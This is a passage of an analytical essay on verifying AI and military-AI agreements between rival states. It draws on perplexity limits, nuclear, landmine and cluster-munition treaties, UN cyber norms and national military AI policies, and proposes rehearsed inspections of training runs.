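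The measure would also be easy to manipulate. A company under a limit would want its model to look worse, so it could leave the kind of text used in the test out of pretraining and train the model on it later. Even without manipulation, scores are hard to compare because companies cut text into pieces of different sizes. If one company's pieces are twice as long as another's, a model that predicts the text equally well will have a perplexity of 16 instead of 4. Scoring by the character would solve that problem, but Mowshowitz notes that differences in training methods and data also affect the numbers. OpenAI tests its models on its own private code, which it can hardly give rivals so they can repeat the test.

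States would find a perplexity limit harder to verify than a computing limit, because inspectors could not determine a model's score from satellite images or electricity bills. They would have to run the model or trust someone who had. The exchange did lead two competitors to publish figures that companies normally keep private. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's charts included three unreleased models. Outsiders could therefore see some of the company's progress before release.

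### Why rivals kept or broken earlier agreements

Inspection makes cheating riskier, but a state may still decide it is worth the risk. Roughly, cheating is worthwhile if the gain is larger than the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty has to be more than twice the gain to deter cheating, and if they catch one in twenty, it has to be more than twenty times the gain. A government that expects advanced AI to decide the balance of power might not be deterred by any penalty that other states could credibly threaten.

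Nuclear history offers some evidence of when rivals accept limits. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from it. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, contrasts two attempts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, but the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve America's lead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 succeeded because by then each superpower could destroy the other, and both preferred that no more countries acquire the bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues expect no similar deal on AI until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like.

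Scher and colleagues' proposal avoids one fault of the Baruch Plan, since it would end the American lead instead of protecting it. But losing that lead gives the United States a stronger reason to refuse the proposal.

Ding, whose work is also in Hatz's review, finds that complex nuclear safety technology was harder to share than simple technology because sharing it required close cooperation and put more secrets at risk. Two rivals could probably exchange a list of good testing practices long before they let each other's engineers test a targeting model.

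An agreement with good inspections may still not last. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year. The two countries suspended inspections during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed them, Russia stopped taking part in the treaty in 2023, and it expired in February 2026. A ban without inspections, such as the Biological Weapons Convention, can fail far more seriously. The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, which Russia acknowledged only in 1992.

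Some strategists would rely on the threat of sabotage. Fujimoto and Benz describe a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues under which rivals would disable any state's project to dominate AI. This approach requires the same information as a treaty, because a government has to know about a project before it can sabotage it.

The nuclear cases can show why governments want limits, but they are a poor guide to checking whether those limits are kept. Governments built nuclear weapons, whereas private companies lead in AI, and AI changes much faster than governments can negotiate a treaty.

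### What landmine and cluster-munition treaties changed

The leading military powers have joined few of the agreements on AI in war. In *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*, Pearson asks whether such agreements have any effect in practice when the strongest countries openly sideline them. Agreements on landmines provide the longest record on that question.

Members of the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Recorded casualties from mines and similar devices fell from over 9,000 in 1999 to roughly 3,500 in 2013. Some countries outside the treaty also changed their behaviour. The United States used anti-personnel mines on only one known occasion in the three decades after the 1991 Gulf War. But it had stopped exporting them in 1992, before the treaty existed, so the campaign against mines may deserve more credit than the treaty itself.

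Cluster munitions scatter many small bombs, and those that don't explode on impact can kill civilians later. The countries that joined the 2008 treaty banning them had destroyed all their declared stockpiles by the end of 2023. A treaty can also affect a manufacturer in a country that never joined. The United States stayed out, but announced in 2008 that after 2018 it would use only cluster munitions that left at most 1 percent of their bombs unexploded. In 2016 Textron, their last American maker, stopped production, citing a shortage of orders and the political climate.

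These effects weakened when war seemed closer. In 2017 the Pentagon dropped its 2018 deadline, partly because of North Korea. The United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024, although Ukraine belongs to the mine treaty. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster-munition treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland then left the mine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. Russia, which belongs to neither treaty, has used both weapons extensively in Ukraine. Recorded mine casualties rose above 6,000 in 2024.

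Legally binding rules did slow some withdrawals. Members of the mine treaty must give six months' notice before leaving, and a country at war cannot complete its withdrawal until the war ends. Ukraine instead announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, which the text does not allow. A government can leave a voluntary declaration on AI by announcing its exit or simply ignoring the declaration.

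The comparison is of limited use for AI. Neither treaty has standing inspectors, and much of the checking falls to campaigners and journalists, who can photograph a mine or count the wounded in a hospital but can't photograph a drone's settings. Armies had also used mines for decades and could judge what they would lose by giving them up, whereas most are still finding out what AI can do for them. The cases do show that a ban the great powers haven't joined can change some of their conduct in peacetime, but there is much less reason to hope that it would restrain a country that feels threatened.

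### The record of the cyber norms

Software that states use in secret is a closer match for military AI, and the UN has had voluntary cyber norms since 2015. On 23 December of that year, the General Assembly called on states to follow them. The same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in western Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with that attack and with NotPetya, malware that spread worldwide in 2017 and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage, according to the White House. Russia denied involvement.

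Countries other than Russia have also been accused of ignoring the norms. In 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had entered American energy, water and transport networks, apparently to prepare for sabotage in a future crisis. In 2019 The New York Times reported that the United States had placed code in Russia's power grid for a similar purpose.

A narrower promise seemed to do better at first. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets to help its companies. The security company FireEye reported the following year that break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen sharply. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, after the United States charged five Chinese officers with hacking and while China was reorganising its armed forces. In 2018 American officials said that China was breaking the promise.

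So the norms have not stopped serious attacks, and the best apparent success began too early for the agreement to explain it. But the norms have made it easier to respond, because governments that publicly blame another state can point to a rule it accepted. In 2020 the European Union imposed sanctions on a Russian military intelligence unit over NotPetya and the attacks on Ukraine's grid. These penalties came years later, however, and seem small compared with the damage.

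If a government called off an operation against a foreign hospital because of the norms, nobody outside it would know, so the record of violations probably makes the norms look somewhat weaker than they are. Evidence about military AI would be even scarcer. Investigators can often trace an intrusion through the victim's network, but an army's misuse of targeting software may leave records only on its own computers.

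### Military policy since the 2023 declarations

Several armed forces have changed their AI policies since the Hague summit and the Political Declaration, but it is much harder to show that either one caused the changes.

Britain's defence ministry issued a directive on dependable AI in November 2024, with detailed requirements for the people who develop and use AI systems. The requirements resemble what Britain had endorsed in the Declaration, but the ministry had already set out its principles for safe and responsible AI in 2022, so it might well have written the directive without the Declaration.

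The United States revised its directive on autonomous weapons in January 2023, before either text. In October 2024 the Biden administration went further with a framework for AI in national security. It prohibited some uses, including removing human control over actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions, and required agencies to test and keep track of high-impact systems. American officials had turned their international promises into instructions for their own agencies. But they had also written the Declaration, so it and the framework may simply reflect what that administration already wanted.

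In May 2025 the next administration's defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent office for testing weapons by about half. The Declaration's provisions on testing did not prevent this, and the United States did not have to withdraw from anything or explain itself to the other endorsing states. The cut shows that a government can change its mind about a voluntary text with few consequences. It doesn't prove that American forces test AI less carefully, because the individual services also run tests.

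Both countries had policies on military AI before 2023, so they are weak tests of whether the declarations had any effect. An army that had no such policy would be a better test, particularly if it adopted testing rules soon after endorsing a declaration and copied some of its wording.

### Evidence that would settle the matter

Internal documents would be the most convincing evidence that the Declaration had changed a government's decision. For example, the minutes of a procurement meeting might show that officers wanted a targeting system, that it failed a test, and that the minister refused it because the country had endorsed the Declaration. Governments could publish less detailed evidence without exposing secrets by reporting each year how many systems their senior reviewers had approved, restricted and rejected.

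The sponsors of the structured dialogue could also run an experiment. If they offered outside reviews of testing procedures, and more armies volunteered than the reviewers could visit in one year, the sponsors could choose the order of visits by lot. Any improvement among the armies reviewed first that did not appear among those still waiting would probably come from the reviews, since chance alone had decided the order. The result would apply only to armies willing to let reviewers in.

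The useful test of an agreement between rivals is whether a state keeps a promise when doing so puts it at a disadvantage. For example, it might report a serious accident with an AI system before anyone else had noticed, or delay a large training run because inspectors had not finished their work. Developers could rehearse such inspections now. Two companies in different countries could let a third party check one declared training run from its chips, power use and saved fingerprints, while a separate team tried to hide a second run from the same inspectors. The share of hidden runs that the inspectors found would give negotiators a measured estimate of the chance of detection.
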